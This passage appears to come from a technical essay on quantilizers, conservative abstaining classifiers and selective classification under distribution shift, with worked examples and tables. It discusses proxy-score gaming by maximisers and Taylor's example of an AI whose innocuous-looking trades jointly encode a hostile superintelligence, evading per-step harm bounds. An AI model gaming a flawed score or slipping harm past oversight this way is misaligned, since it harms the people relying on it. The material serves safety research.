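Narrowing from $q = 1$ to $q = 0.5$ replaces the least productive action with better ones, adding 1.86 to the expected score and 1.5 to the expected hidden cost. Narrowing again to 0.2 adds 4.08 to the score, but 3 of that comes from the invented emergency, and the hidden cost rises by 4.5. Below about $q = 0.135$, the charity would be better off with no fundraiser. The expected score rises all the way down the table, so operators who watch only the score get no warning of this.

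Operators cannot see the hidden cost, but if they know that it averages 1.5 under $\gamma$, they can calculate the last column. The probability of the invented emergency is always at its cap, so a cost that falls only there does as much damage as any cost with that average could. The true values in the table therefore equal the guaranteed values.

The operators can test whether a given $q$ is too small by comparing the guaranteed value with the score of the best action still below its probability limit. Increasing $q$ slightly adds more of that action, which raises the guarantee if the action scores above it and lowers the guarantee otherwise. At $q = 0.2$ the guarantee is 1.30 and the photograph scores 2, so increasing $q$ helps. At $q = 0.5$ the guarantee is 1.72 and the next action, the usual letter, scores only 1, so the operators should stop.

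To apply this test, the operators need a value for $\varepsilon$. They could estimate it by drawing actions from $\gamma$, carrying them out and asking people to judge the damage. But human fundraisers invent an emergency only once in 100 attempts, so a trial of 50 draws has about a 60 per cent chance of including no invented emergencies. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ would then be zero, and the test would lead the operators to maximise, which has a true value of −50. They have to use judgement to allow for harms too rare to appear in the trial.

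The difficulty of the task also limits the choice of $q$. If human fundraisers reach some target once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ reaches it at most one time in ten, however good its ranking. To be confident of success, the operators would need a $q$ of about 0.001, and the hidden harm could then be 1,000 times that of $\gamma$. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor et al. (2016) say the main problem with quantilizers is finding a distribution that is safe to sample from at random and whose top 1 per cent will probably solve the task. MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if $\gamma$ almost never does. But if real cures are just as rare under $\gamma$, a $q$ small enough to find them reliably gives no useful protection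 against that plan.

Carey tested quantilizers with several values of $q$, from 0.01 to 0.5, on three simulated tasks where the score differed from true performance. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, but the real aim was to finish quickly. In Hopper, a simulated robot earned points for leaning forward, but the aim was to keep going and cover distance. In Video Pinball, the score left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Carey compared them with a system that imitated all the demonstrations and one that maximised the score.

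The maximisers scored highly but performed badly on all three tasks, and the quantilizers performed better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better on Hopper, but larger values of $q$ brought little improvement. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This was surprising for Video Pinball because it is the only task that meets the conditions of the guarantee theorem. The amount of data may be part of the explanation, since Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball, and 1 per cent of 380 is about four games. The tests are good evidence against maximising a flawed score, but they give little guidance on which $q$ to use.

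### A proxy with errors in the worst places

In the post of January 2016 on Goodhart's law, Taylor derived the quantilizer in a second way, by treating the proxy as an estimate of the true utility $V$. The operators know only that the estimate is accurate on average over the actions that $\gamma$ produces:

$$\sum_a \gamma(a)\,|U(a)-V(a)|\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

An imaginary adversary sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst $V$ that satisfies this limit. The agent may also do nothing, which is worth zero.

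The adversary never sets $V$ above $U$, because that would use part of the permitted error to help the agent. So $V = U - c$ for some non-negative $c$ that averages at most $\varepsilon$ under $\gamma$, and the problem is the same as before. For each ratio bound $B$, the agent's best reply is again a quantilizer, and its guaranteed value is the expected score minus $\varepsilon B$. The agent picks the $B$ that maximizes this value and acts only if the maximum is positive.

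The solution has a simple form. Let $v$ be the level at which

$$\sum_a \gamma(a)\max\{0,\;U(a)-v\}=\varepsilon.$$

If $v$ is positive, it is the highest value that any policy can guarantee. The adversary can lower the true utility of every action that scores above $v$ to exactly $v$, and by the equation, this uses all of the permitted error. In the fundraising example with $\varepsilon = 1.5$, $v$ is 1.72. The adversary lowers the true utility of the invented emergency by 98.28, of telephoning by 2.28 and of the photograph by 0.28. No action is then worth more than 1.72, so no policy is either. The 0.5-quantilizer is worth exactly 1.72 in this case, and at least 1.72 for every other $V$ within the limit.

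Solving the equation for other values of $\varepsilon$ gives the agent's best choice in each case.

| Average error ε | Best choice | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.96 | Invent an emergency every time (q = 0.01) | 100 down to 4 |
| 0.96 to 1.36 | q = 0.2 | 4 down to 2 |
| 1.36 to 1.86 | q = 0.5 | 2 down to 1 |
| 1.86 to 2.86 | Copy γ (q = 1) | 1 down to 0 |
| Above 2.86 | Do nothing | 0 |

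The first row is correct given its assumptions. Human fundraisers invent an emergency 1 per cent of the time. If the average error is at most 0.96, the score overstates the value of that action by at most 96, so the action is worth at least 4.

Maximising never gives the best guaranteed value when $\gamma$ spreads its probability over a continuum of actions, $\varepsilon$ is above zero, and the average score under $\gamma$ is finite. The top fraction $q$ contributes $q\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]$ to that average, and this contribution shrinks to zero as $q$ does. The guaranteed value is the contribution minus $\varepsilon$, all divided by $q$. It turns negative once the contribution falls below $\varepsilon$, then falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

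Taylor et al. openly assume an adversary, who picks the least convenient cost function among those that assign little expected cost to the average action. This may seem too pessimistic, since nobody leaves things out of a score to hurt its users. The best defence of the assumption is Goodhart's law, which implies that a strong optimiser encounters errors much larger than the average.

The pessimism can still greatly reduce the value achieved. If every kind of fundraising did the same hidden damage of 1.5, always taking the top action would yield a value of 98.5, while the 0.5-quantilizer would yield only 3.22. Operators with good evidence about where the errors lie should use that evidence.

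### The same calculation in finance

Financial risk managers use a measure called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 5 per cent of outcomes for a portfolio. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, writes $\alpha$ for the share of cases outside this tail, so the worst 5 per cent corresponds to $\alpha = 0.95$, or $q = 0.05$ in the notation used here. The measure also has a dual form, an equivalent definition as an optimisation over probability distributions. It is the largest expected loss under any distribution whose density ratio to the original is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$:

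$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-q}(X)=\max_{p\,\le\,\gamma/q}\;\sum_a p(a)\,X(a).$$

If $X$ is the proxy utility, the left side is the average score of the top fraction $q$ of $\gamma$, and the right side is the highest expected score possible under the ratio bound. The quantilizer is the distribution that achieves this maximum. Rockafellar's measure also matches the quantilizer at both extremes, since it becomes the ordinary average at $\alpha = 0$ and the largest value as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In finance, though, the alternative distributions are scenarios that a cautious investor fears, whereas an agent produces its own distribution by acting.

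Rockafellar gives another formula that finds the average score and the cut-off together:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-q}(U)=\min_{C}\Big\{C+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max\{0,\,U-C\}\big]\Big\}.$$

Any $C$ that achieves the minimum is a threshold for the top fraction $q$. For the charity at $q = 0.5$, setting $C = 2$ gives $2 + 2 \times 1.36 = 4.72$, the expected score in the table. A designer can therefore find the threshold by searching over one number.

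Substituting the hidden cost for $X$ gives a tighter limit on harm. No policy that satisfies the ratio bound can have a higher expected cost than the average cost over the costliest fraction $q$ of $\gamma$. That average never exceeds $\varepsilon/q$ and may be much lower. For example, if no action can cost the charity more than 10, its expected loss at $q = 0.01$ is at most 10, although $\varepsilon/q$ is 150.

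### Why not discard the very top?

A quantilizer first gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the constraint allows, even though the highest scores are the most likely to be wrong. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always taking the 99th-percentile action, might seem safer.

In the fundraising example, suppose a policy rules out the invented emergency and otherwise fills the allowances at $q = 0.5$. It telephones with probability 0.38, sends the photograph with probability 0.60 and sends the usual letter with probability 0.02. Its true expected value is 2.74, compared with 1.72 for the quantilizer, but its designer has to know which action does the damage. If the operators know only that the hidden cost averages 1.5 under $\gamma$, all of it might fall on telephoning, at about 7.9 per call. This policy's expected value would then be −0.26, while the quantilizer's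 would still be 1.72. Both lose 3 through telephoning, but the quantilizer also gains the proxy utility of the invented emergency, which does no harm in this case.

Discarding the top makes sense if the operators know that errors grow faster than scores do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies how a goal relates to an imperfect measure of it within the top fraction of scores, as that fraction shrinks. For reasonable distributions of the goal and the error, the correlation between measure and goal there can fall to nearly zero or become negative. For some distributions, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Someone who knew the distribution of the error could work out the best percentile and take the action at that percentile every time instead of choosing at random.

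The result may be very sensitive to mistakes about that distribution. Suppose the operators believe that genuine scores never exceed 10 and that higher scores come from a glitch, which can produce any score up to 100. They tell the system to take the action that scores closest to 10. If genuine scores actually never exceed 8, the system will always pick an action whose score comes from the glitch.

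Reliable knowledge of this kind belongs in the proxy utility. If the operators lower the scores of actions they know are scored too high, the quantilizer will rank those actions near the bottom, and the operators won't need a separate rule to discard the top-ranked actions.

### Is a quantilizer only a maximiser with few bits?

One critic argues that a $q$-quantilizer is effectively a perfect maximiser whose plans must fit into about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or roughly seven bits at $q = 0.01$. The critic adds that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with that, so they should not be satisfied with quantilizers either.

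If the base distribution favours short plans, a quantilizer with $q$ of about $2^{-n}$ scores roughly as well as a maximiser limited to plans of about $n$ bits. The maximiser's plan makes up at least about $2^{-n}$ of the base distribution, so the quantilizer scores at least as well. Conversely, suppose a pseudo-random generator lists plans drawn from the base distribution. About one plan in $2^n$ belongs to the top fraction $2^{-n}$, so one will probably appear within the first few multiples of $2^n$ entries. The maximiser can specify that plan by its position in the list, which takes about $n$ bits plus a constant, so it scores as well as the quantilizer.

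Both halves compare the agents' scores and leave out hidden cost. The maximiser doesn't have to use its bits to pick from the list. It will use them to specify whichever short plan scores highest, which may be a plan people hardly ever follow. Two bits are enough to specify any of the charity's four actions, so a two-bit maximiser invents an emergency every time, which has a true value of −50. The corresponding quantilizer, with $q = 0.25$, does so with probability 0.04, and its true expected value is 1.44.

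The objection does hold when the base distribution consists of random computer programs. An $n$-bit program then has a probability of about $2^{-n}$, so a maximiser that always runs it has a density ratio of about $2^n$ and roughly satisfies the quantilizer's bound. But operators have no reason to trust random programs on average, so limiting expected cost to a multiple of theirs is not reassuring. When $\gamma$ describes human behaviour, a system with a few bits of choice stays within the ratio bound if it uses them to choose among fresh draws from $\gamma$, for example by drawing $1/q$ actions and keeping the best.

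## When to abstain on inputs that training rarely produced

Taylor's conservative classifier applies the ratio bound to inputs that the system does not choose, limiting how often the system may answer each one.

Let $c(x)$ be the hidden cost of acting on the classifier's output for the input $x$. The makers know that it averages at most 1 over the training distribution $p_{\text{train}}$, which fixes the unit of cost. The next input comes from another distribution, $p_{\text{test}}$, which the system has to predict. Abstaining costs $k$, whatever the input. Under an acceptance policy $\pi$, the expected cost of the next input is

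$$\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\big[\pi(x)\,c(x)+(1-\pi(x))\,k\big].$$

Because $c$ is unknown, the system picks the policy that does best against the worst possible $c$ among non-negative functions whose average over the training distribution is at most 1.

### From a limit on harm to a rule for answering

Suppose the makers want to keep the expected harm from answering, $\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\pi(x)c(x)$, at or below some number $B$. The product $p_{\text{test}}(x)\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ arrives and the system answers it. Putting this product in place of the policy's probability in the equivalence proof for quantilizers shows that the limit holds for every allowed $c$ exactly when

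$$p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\pi(x)\;\le\;B\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

The products need not add up to 1, because the system may abstain. $B$ can therefore be less than 1 here, unlike in a quantilizer.

Every abstention costs $k$, so the system should answer as often as the caps permit. Each cap concerns a single input, so the system can raise each $\pi(x)$ to its own limit:

$$\pi(x)=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{B\,p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\Big\}.$$

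An input at most $B$ times as common in use as in training always gets an answer. An input $10B$ times as common gets an answer one time in ten, and an input that never occurs in training gets none. The worst-case cost is

$$k\sum_x\max\{0,\;p_{\text{test}}(x)-B\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\}\;+\;B.$$

The sum multiplied by $k$ is the cost of abstaining, and the final $B$ is the most harm that answering can do.

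Raising $B$ by a small amount $\delta$ increases the possible harm by $\delta$. It also makes the system abstain less on inputs whose density ratio exceeds $B$, which reduces the loss from abstaining by $k\delta$ times the probability of those inputs under $p_{\text{train}}$. Raising $B$ is therefore worthwhile as long as that probability is above $1/k$. The best $B$ is the smallest one for which inputs whose ratio exceeds $B$ have probability at most $1/k$ under $p_{\text{train}}$.

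### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital uses a program to read chest scans. The program misreads 1 in 100 training scans, and each misreading carries a loss of 100, so relying on it carries an average loss of 1 per scan. Referring a scan to a radiologist carries a loss of 20. Then a new lung disease raises the share of scans with an unfamiliar pattern from 1 per cent to 40 per cent.

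| Scan | Training probability | Test probability | Density ratio | Chance that the program answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Unusual | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar pattern | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.028 |

With $k = 20$, the inputs above the threshold can have a total training probability of at most 0.05. Scans with a ratio above 0.56 make up 0.10 of the training distribution, which exceeds this limit, and scans with a ratio above 1.11 make up only 0.01, so $B$ is about 1.11. The program reads about 2.8 per cent of the unfamiliar scans and refers the rest, and the worst-case loss is about 8.9 per scan. Referring every scan would give a loss of 20. Referring none could give a loss of 40, because if all the errors in training were on the unfamiliar pattern, the program misreads that pattern every time.

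No policy can guarantee an expected cost below 8.89. Suppose the hidden cost of reading a scan is 0 if it is ordinary, 8.89 if it is unusual and 20 if it is unfamiliar, which averages 1 in training. An unfamiliar scan costs 20 whether the program reads or refers it, and an unusual scan costs at least 8.89. Every policy therefore has an expected cost of at least $0.10\times8.89+0.40\times20=8.89$.

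The same number is the average density ratio over the 5 per cent of the training distribution where that ratio is highest. This 5 per cent consists of the 1 per cent with a ratio of 40 and another 4 per cent with a ratio of 1.11. The average is Rockafellar's conditional value at risk, with the density ratio as the loss and a tail of $1/k$. The makers can therefore calculate their guarantee by ranking training inputs by how much more common they have become.

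The policy changes with the price of a referral as follows.

| Cost of a referral, k | Best B | Ordinary | Unusual | Unfamiliar | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | k |
| 1 to 10 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.56 + 0.44k |
| 10 to 100 | 1.11 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 1.11 + 0.39k |
| Above 100 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

In the last row a referral costs more than a misreading, so the program should never refer.

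### Many inputs

If the system will receive $n$ inputs, Taylor replaces $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ with $\alpha(x)$, the expected number of times that $x$ will appear:

$$\pi(x)=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{B\,p_{\text{train}}(x)}{\alpha(x)}\Big\}.$$

The best $B$ still leaves at most $1/k$ of the training distribution above the threshold. The system can ignore the order of the inputs and everything it has already seen, because the total cost depends only on the expected number of times it answers each input.

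If all the inputs come independently from one distribution, $\alpha$ and $B$ both grow in proportion to $n$ and the policy stays the same, but it changes when conditions vary. Suppose a program identifies plants from photographs, with equal numbers of training photographs from every month, and it will receive one photograph a month for a year. Abstaining incurs a loss of 5. In January the next photograph is certain to be from January, so its density ratio is 12. Answering could therefore incur a loss of 12, and the single-input rule abstains. The same happens every month, for a total loss of 60. Over the whole year, though, the photographs match the training mix. If answering the January photograph incurs a loss of 12, answering the other eleven must incur none, so the total loss from answering all twelve is at most 12 and the batch rule answers them all.

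The saving depends on the same cost function applying all year and on the total cost being the sum of each answer's cost. The second condition fails when mistakes compound.

### Where the rule fails

Taylor lists several weaknesses, and timestamps may be the most awkward. If every input carries a date, the training distribution gives probability zero to any input that arrives after training ends. Every new input then has an infinite density ratio, so the system always abstains. A serial number on a new scanner would have the same effect.

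Deleting the date makes the ratio finite again, but it also narrows the guarantee, as merging two of the kitchen robot's actions did. The bound then covers only costs that do not depend on the date. Sometimes costs do depend on it, because the same shadow on a lung may indicate one disease in 2018 and another in 2021. Someone has to decide which details are harmless to delete, since the density ratio does not identify them.

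The rule also needs an accurate prediction of $p_{\text{test}}$. Suppose the hospital predicts probabilities of 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02, the last being for the unfamiliar pattern. The best $B$ is then 1.44, and the program reads 72 per cent of the unfamiliar scans, with a calculated worst-case cost of about 1.6. If the pattern actually appears in 40 per cent of scans, the cost can reach 31. Taylor suggests consulting several predictors, at least one of them accurate, and choosing the policy that does best in the worst case across all of them.

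Predictions are especially difficult when the system's outputs influence later inputs. If the program keeps missing a disease, patients return with more advanced forms of it. The derivation ignores such effects by treating $p_{\text{test}}$ as fixed.

Taylor is also uneasy that the system has some chance of answering any input that could occur in training, however unfamiliar. In the hospital, reading 2.8 per cent of the unfamiliar scans does not raise the worst-case cost, because the hidden cost cannot fall entirely on those scans and also entirely on the unusual ones. But the gain is small, since referring every unfamiliar scan would raise the worst-case cost only from 8.9 to 9.1. In general, refusing every input whose ratio exceeds $B$ adds at most $B$ to the worst-case cost and at most doubles it, an increase that operators who dislike the gamble can usually accept.

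### What a known class of classifiers adds

In 1957, long before Taylor's rule, Chow analysed character-recognition programs that may decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the right label is unclear, from novelty rejection, where the program had little or no training data. Taylor's rule is a form of novelty rejection. Most research on programs that may abstain has assumed that test inputs come from the training distribution. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still describes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their correct labels do not, as underexplored for such programs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists practical remedies, including statistical tests that detect a shift and weighting by the density ratio.

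*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees for abstention under an arbitrary shift. The guarantees require that one fixed function, from a class the learner knows, gives the correct label of every input in training and in use. The class must have a finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. The learner also needs a batch of unlabeled test inputs.

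These assumptions let a program answer some inputs that Taylor's rule would make it refuse. Suppose a patient is ill if a blood test reading exceeds some unknown cut-off. In the training data, readings up to 60 came from healthy patients and readings from 70 to 90 came from ill ones. Under Taylor's rule, the program abstains on a reading of 95 because it is new. But every cut-off that fits the training data gives the answer "ill", so a program given this class of classifiers can answer safely. It has reason to abstain only on readings between 60 and 70, where cut-offs that fit the data can give different answers. A new timestamp is also no reason to abstain if no classifier in the class uses the date, because it cannot change any of their answers.

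The answer at 95 depends on the assumption that the true function is a simple cut-off. If the instrument fails above 90 and gives healthy patients high readings, that assumption is false, and the program confidently gets those patients wrong. Taylor's bound covers this case because it holds for every cost function. Both approaches assume that the correct treatment of a given input stays the same between training and use.

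The algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a classifier that fits the training labels. It then searches the same class of functions for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training inputs but disagrees on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. When it finds one, it rejects every test input on which the two disagree, then searches again using the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than $\varepsilon$ of the original test batch, so the search ends within $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The accepted inputs that the first classifier gets wrong then make up at most $\varepsilon$ of the batch, because the true function is in the class and would otherwise have met the search criteria.

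With $n$ training inputs and $n$ test inputs, the error rate on new inputs and the rejection rate on inputs like those in training are both of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $d = 10$ and $n$ = one million, the theorem guarantees with high confidence that the program rejects at most about 3.4 per cent of inputs like those in training and mislabels at most about 7 per cent of test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for every class.

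The program has no fixed limit on how many test inputs it may reject, since in some settings it should reject nearly all of them. The density ratio limits unnecessary rejections. Among inputs that are at most $\Lambda$ times as common in testing as in training, the program rejects at most $\Lambda$ times as many as it would in training. This is the event form of the ratio bound, with rejection as the event.

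The guarantees weaken considerably if the class contains no perfect classifier. If the best classifier in it has an error rate of $\eta$ in both settings, no method can guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. When $\eta$ is 2 per cent, this bound is 5 per cent.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler method on eight handwritten lower-case letters. They trained one program to recognise the letters and another to tell training images from test images, then rejected images that the second program scored as likely test images. This score rises with the density ratio, so the method is close to Taylor's rule with a firm cut-off. In one trial, half the test images were capitals. In the other, half were near-copies of a single misclassified example of each letter, with one pixel slightly changed. With a suitable cut-off, the method had low error and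 rejected few ordinary letters in both trials. SelectiveNet, an existing network that can abstain, had an error rate under 1 per cent in the trial with capitals but about 77 per cent in the one with copies. No single copy looks unusual, so a program can detect the attack only from the number of copies.

### When abstaining has a price

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for an error and a fixed amount $a$ for abstaining. They keep the assumption of a known class of VC dimension $d$, and prove that the expected cost per test input is at most

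$$\min_{B\ge1}\;\Big[a\sum_x\max\{0,\;p_{\text{test}}(x)-B\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\}+B\,\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}\Big].$$

The last fraction bounds the error rate on training-like inputs. Dividing the whole expression by this fraction gives Taylor's worst-case cost, with $k$ equal to $a$ divided by the fraction. The proof also uses Taylor's rule, under which the policy abstains with probability $\max\{0,\,1-B\,p_{\text{train}}(x)/p_{\text{test}}(x)\}$.

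That policy appears only in the proof, and the algorithm never computes a density ratio. It considers every classifier in the class that fits the training labels, and picks the abstention probabilities that minimise the highest loss any of them would imply for the test batch, all of which it can calculate from the data it has. The true function is one of these classifiers, so the real loss cannot exceed the calculated one, apart from a small rounding term. Because the algorithm picks the best abstention probabilities available, it does at least as well on this measure as Taylor's rule would with both distributions known. The method therefore does not need an accurate predictor, but it does need a batch of real test inputs before the program has to answer.

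For $d = 10$ and a million inputs of each kind, the last fraction is about 0.04 per cent, far below the 3.4 per cent in the guarantee for Rejectron. With a penalty for abstaining, the learner no longer has to keep rejections of training-like inputs rare, so it can abstain where the two distributions overlap only slightly.

The density ratio matters more here than the overall distance between the distributions. Kalai and Kanade give an example in which training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and test inputs from 0 to ½. Half the probability has moved, but the density ratio is never above 2, so a program that answers everything at most doubles its error rate. If errors are rare enough, answering everything is better than abstaining on half the inputs.

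The method also works when an adversary who sees the classifier replaces any of the test inputs. With high probability, the loss is at most $a$ times the fraction replaced, plus a term of order $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, much as if the program knew which inputs to refuse. When the inputs come from a shifted distribution, the bound holds only on average, because the number of unfamiliar inputs in a batch varies by chance. Kalai and Kanade show that this variation can add about $a/\sqrt{n}$ to the loss.

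Abstention can also be unfair, because people whose cases were rare in training get fewer answers. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method where commercial programs misjudge dark-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more varied training data instead, even if that costs more. The same advice applies to Taylor's rule, which by design abstains most on groups whose share has grown most since training.

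### Which classes a computer can handle

Both algorithms use a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier in a class, and for many simple classes there is probably no efficient way to do this. Three 2026 results help show where abstention under distribution shift is practical.

Some algorithms reject a whole test set when they detect a shift. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when the training distribution can be anything, this is no easier than judging each input. They convert any efficient algorithm that rejects whole test sets into one that rejects individual inputs. The conversion divides the inputs into regions and rejects those at least $1/\varepsilon$ times as common in use as in training. This is a density-ratio rule applied to regions instead of points, and the rejected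 regions make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution.

Because the two tasks are equivalent, both are hard even for halfspaces, which classify inputs by comparing a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. An efficient method for either would solve a learning-theory problem that has been open for decades and that most researchers believe is intractable.

One way around this is to request more labels. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for halfspaces that works for any pair of distributions, provided the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the test set. In 2015, Taylor similarly proposed that a system that expects an unfamiliar kind of input should first query its users about some examples.

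The other way is to assume a well-behaved training distribution, such as a normal one. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to speed up learning for several classes, exponentially for some. Its algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average is much higher on the test inputs than on the training inputs, rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest, and repeats. Each step removes far more of the test distribution than of the training distribution.

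The process aims for a condition much like the conservative cost constraint. For every non-negative polynomial of low degree, the average over accepted test inputs must be at most about $R$ times the training average, with the inputs that the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0 counted separately. The error rate on accepted inputs is then at most roughly $R$ times the training error, with an allowance for labels that no classifier in the class fits. Limiting the cost functions to polynomials lets a computer check the constraint, as would the proposal to train a bettor against learnable costs. The limitation is safe here because polynomials closely approximate every classifier in the class from above and below.

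### When answers change the next input

None of these methods handles a system whose outputs affect its later inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to that case. A learner imitates an expert, such as a human driver. It has recordings from a training environment that include the expert's actions, and recordings from a new environment that show only the situations the expert met, such as dashcam footage from another city without the steering data.

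The learner follows a policy that fits the training recordings and compares it at every step with a few rival policies that also fit them, called validators. It stops as soon as one validator would act differently. A few validators are enough. If $K$ validators and one further rival are drawn at random from the same distribution, the further rival disagrees before every validator with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, since each of the $K+1$ policies is equally likely to be the sole first to disagree. Goel and colleagues then use a game-theoretic argument to find validators that work against any rival, including the unknown expert.

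When the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, the learner rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it does little worse than the expert before stopping. With $|\Pi|$ candidate policies and $n$ recordings of each kind, the probability of stopping in the training environment and the excess loss in the new one are both of order $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, with loss measured as a fraction of the highest possible loss in one run. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would multiply the number of recordings needed by the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 for runs of 100 steps.

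If policies may act at random, a single disagreement means little. The learner therefore adds up small differences between its own action probabilities and each validator's, and stops when the total passes a threshold. This requires more data, and the number of labelled examples must grow at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^3$ to keep both shortfalls below $\varepsilon$, even when there is only one step.

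The basic guarantee covers only costs incurred before the learner stops, so it would exclude a crash caused by a car stopping in a fast lane. Goel and colleagues therefore analyse a second version that includes costs over the whole journey, with the expert taking over when the learner stops. A low cost in this version means the learner has not left the expert in an unrecoverable situation. Both versions require recordings of the expert acting in the new environment, so neither can help in a setting that no expert has yet entered.

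## What happens over many decisions

A quantilizer that acts once with $q = 0.1$ makes any harm at most ten times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. One that acts every day offers much weaker protection, because density ratios multiply. If it makes $n$ independent choices and keeps each within the ratio bound $B$, then

$$\frac{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)}{\gamma(a_1,\dots,a_n)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(a_i)}{\gamma(a_i)}\;\le\;B^n.$$

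If the density ratio equals its cap $B$ at each of $n$ steps, the ratio for the whole sequence is exactly $B^n$, so even a very cautious per-step bound becomes loose over a long run.

| Ratio bound per step | Share of $\gamma$ discarded at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
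| 1.1 | 9% | 2.6 | 14,000 | about $10^{41}$ |
| 2 | 50% | 1,024 | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{301}$ |

With a bound of 1.01, a quantilizer avoids only the worst 1 per cent of actions at each step. Over 1,000 steps it never takes one of these actions, whereas a person avoids them all in only about one run in 21,000. This difference can be harmful. Suppose a bank lifts all trading limits for anyone who makes 1,000 trades without a bad one. The quantilizer would always get its limits lifted, which would almost never happen for a human trader.

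Keeping the density ratio for a run of 1,000 steps at or below 10 would require a bound of about 1.0023 per step. The quantilizer would then discard only the worst 0.23 per cent of $\gamma$ at each step, so it would come close to copying $\gamma$.

### Two games, separately and together

Taylor's simplest example of repeated choices has two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility. Under $\gamma$, every number is equally likely.

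Quantilizing each game separately at 12.5 per cent means drawing both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. Under $\gamma$, both numbers fall in that range with probability $1/8 \times 1/8 = 1/64$, so the density ratio for those pairs is 64. If all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the expected cost is 64 times what it is under $\gamma$.

To quantilize the two games jointly, the agent ranks pairs of numbers by their total and draws from the top 12.5 per cent, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The density ratio is then 8 at every pair the agent may choose, so for any cost function, the expected cost is at most eight times what it would be under the trusted distribution.

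| Method | Pairs the agent draws from | Largest density ratio | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy $\gamma$ | All | 1 | 1 |
| Separately at 12.5% | Both numbers at least 0.875 | 64 | 1.875 |
| Separately at 35.4% | Both numbers at least 0.646 | 8 | 1.646 |
| Jointly at 12.5% | Total at least 1.5 | 8 | 1.667 |

Widening each separate draw to the top 35.4 per cent also lowers the ratio for the pair to 8, since $0.354^2$ is about $1/8$. The expected score is slightly lower than that of the quantilizer over pairs, which has the highest expected score of any policy within that bound.

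### When costs add up

Separate quantilizing is acceptable if the harm from a pair of actions is just the sum of the harm from each:

$$c(a_1,a_2)=c'(a_1)+c'(a_2).$$

Each quantilized choice has at most $1/q$ times the expected cost of the corresponding choice under $\gamma$, so their total expected cost is also at most $1/q$ times as large, however many choices there are. Taylor calls this weaker requirement the additive cost constraint. The abstention rule for a batch of inputs relies on the same assumption.

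The assumption leaves out outcomes that depend on several decisions together. Suppose a newspaper investigates the charity only if it invents an emergency two weeks in a row. Human fundraisers invent emergencies in both weeks with probability $0.01^2$, or once in 10,000 fortnights. A fundraiser that quantilizes each week at $q = 0.1$ does so with probability $0.1^2$, or once in 100. Quantilizing therefore makes the investigation 100 times as likely, although it makes an invented emergency in any given week only ten times as likely.

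Taylor's counterexample is more extreme. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and $\gamma$ assigns probability one half to buying and one half to selling. Another computer records each order as a bit, 0 for buy and 1 for sell, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the orders happen to spell out the source code of a hostile superintelligence, the computer will run it.

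This sequence of orders has a density ratio of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, although each order has a ratio of only 2 and none is suspicious on its own. Someone who assumed that costs add up across orders would conclude from the ratio of 2 that the AI is at most twice as costly as random trading.

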